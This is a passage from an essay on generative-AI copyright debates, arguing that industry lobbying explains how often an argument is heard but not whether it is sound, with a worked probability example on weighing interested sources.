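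Any lobbying for copyright in raw output has also failed. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) found that nobody had made the case for extra protection of AI outputs. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) explains that the Office rejected a special new right because developers already had patents, trade secrets, investment and the advantage of being first. The British government now proposes to remove the protection that its law already gives such output.

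### Motive and soundness

Industry lobbying can help explain why people hear an argument so often. It may be why a minister repeats a trade association's slogan, or why legislators receive ten briefings on one view and two on another. But lobbying does not show that the argument is wrong, because companies promote sound arguments as readily as unsound ones when the conclusion suits them.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, separated motive from argument when he wrote about the Justice Department's brief in September 2026. He said readers were right to distrust the motives of both the department and OpenAI, but argued that the legal analysis was correct. He may be mistaken about fair use, but showing that would require answering his reasons. Likewise, the studios' and publishers' financial interest in licence fees does not make their case against training wrong.

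Motive does affect how much weight to give somebody's word. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has an even chance of being true. If a company would make the claim 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 90 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from the company raises the probability only to about 51 per cent (95 divided by 185). If a person with no stake, or with a stake on the other side, would make it 60 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from her raises the probability to 75 per cent.

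A company's financial interest matters most when its claims rest on facts that outsiders cannot check. If a developer says that its model rarely reproduces books, readers have to take the company's word for it unless researchers can test the model, and the company's interest is a good reason to ask for that test. But anyone can read the statute and the cases on whether a picture that copies nobody's work still needs a human author to be copyrighted. Under American law, the lack of copying does not establish that the user owns the picture, whoever makes the argument.

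Lobbying can still distort a debate in which every published argument is sound. A company can pay for research on the questions that favour it and leave others unexamined, such as how often ordinary users receive close copies. The remedy is to look for the missing evidence, much of which the companies hold. The 20 million ChatGPT logs that Stein ordered OpenAI to hand over are more useful for this than any figure for its lobbying spending in Washington.
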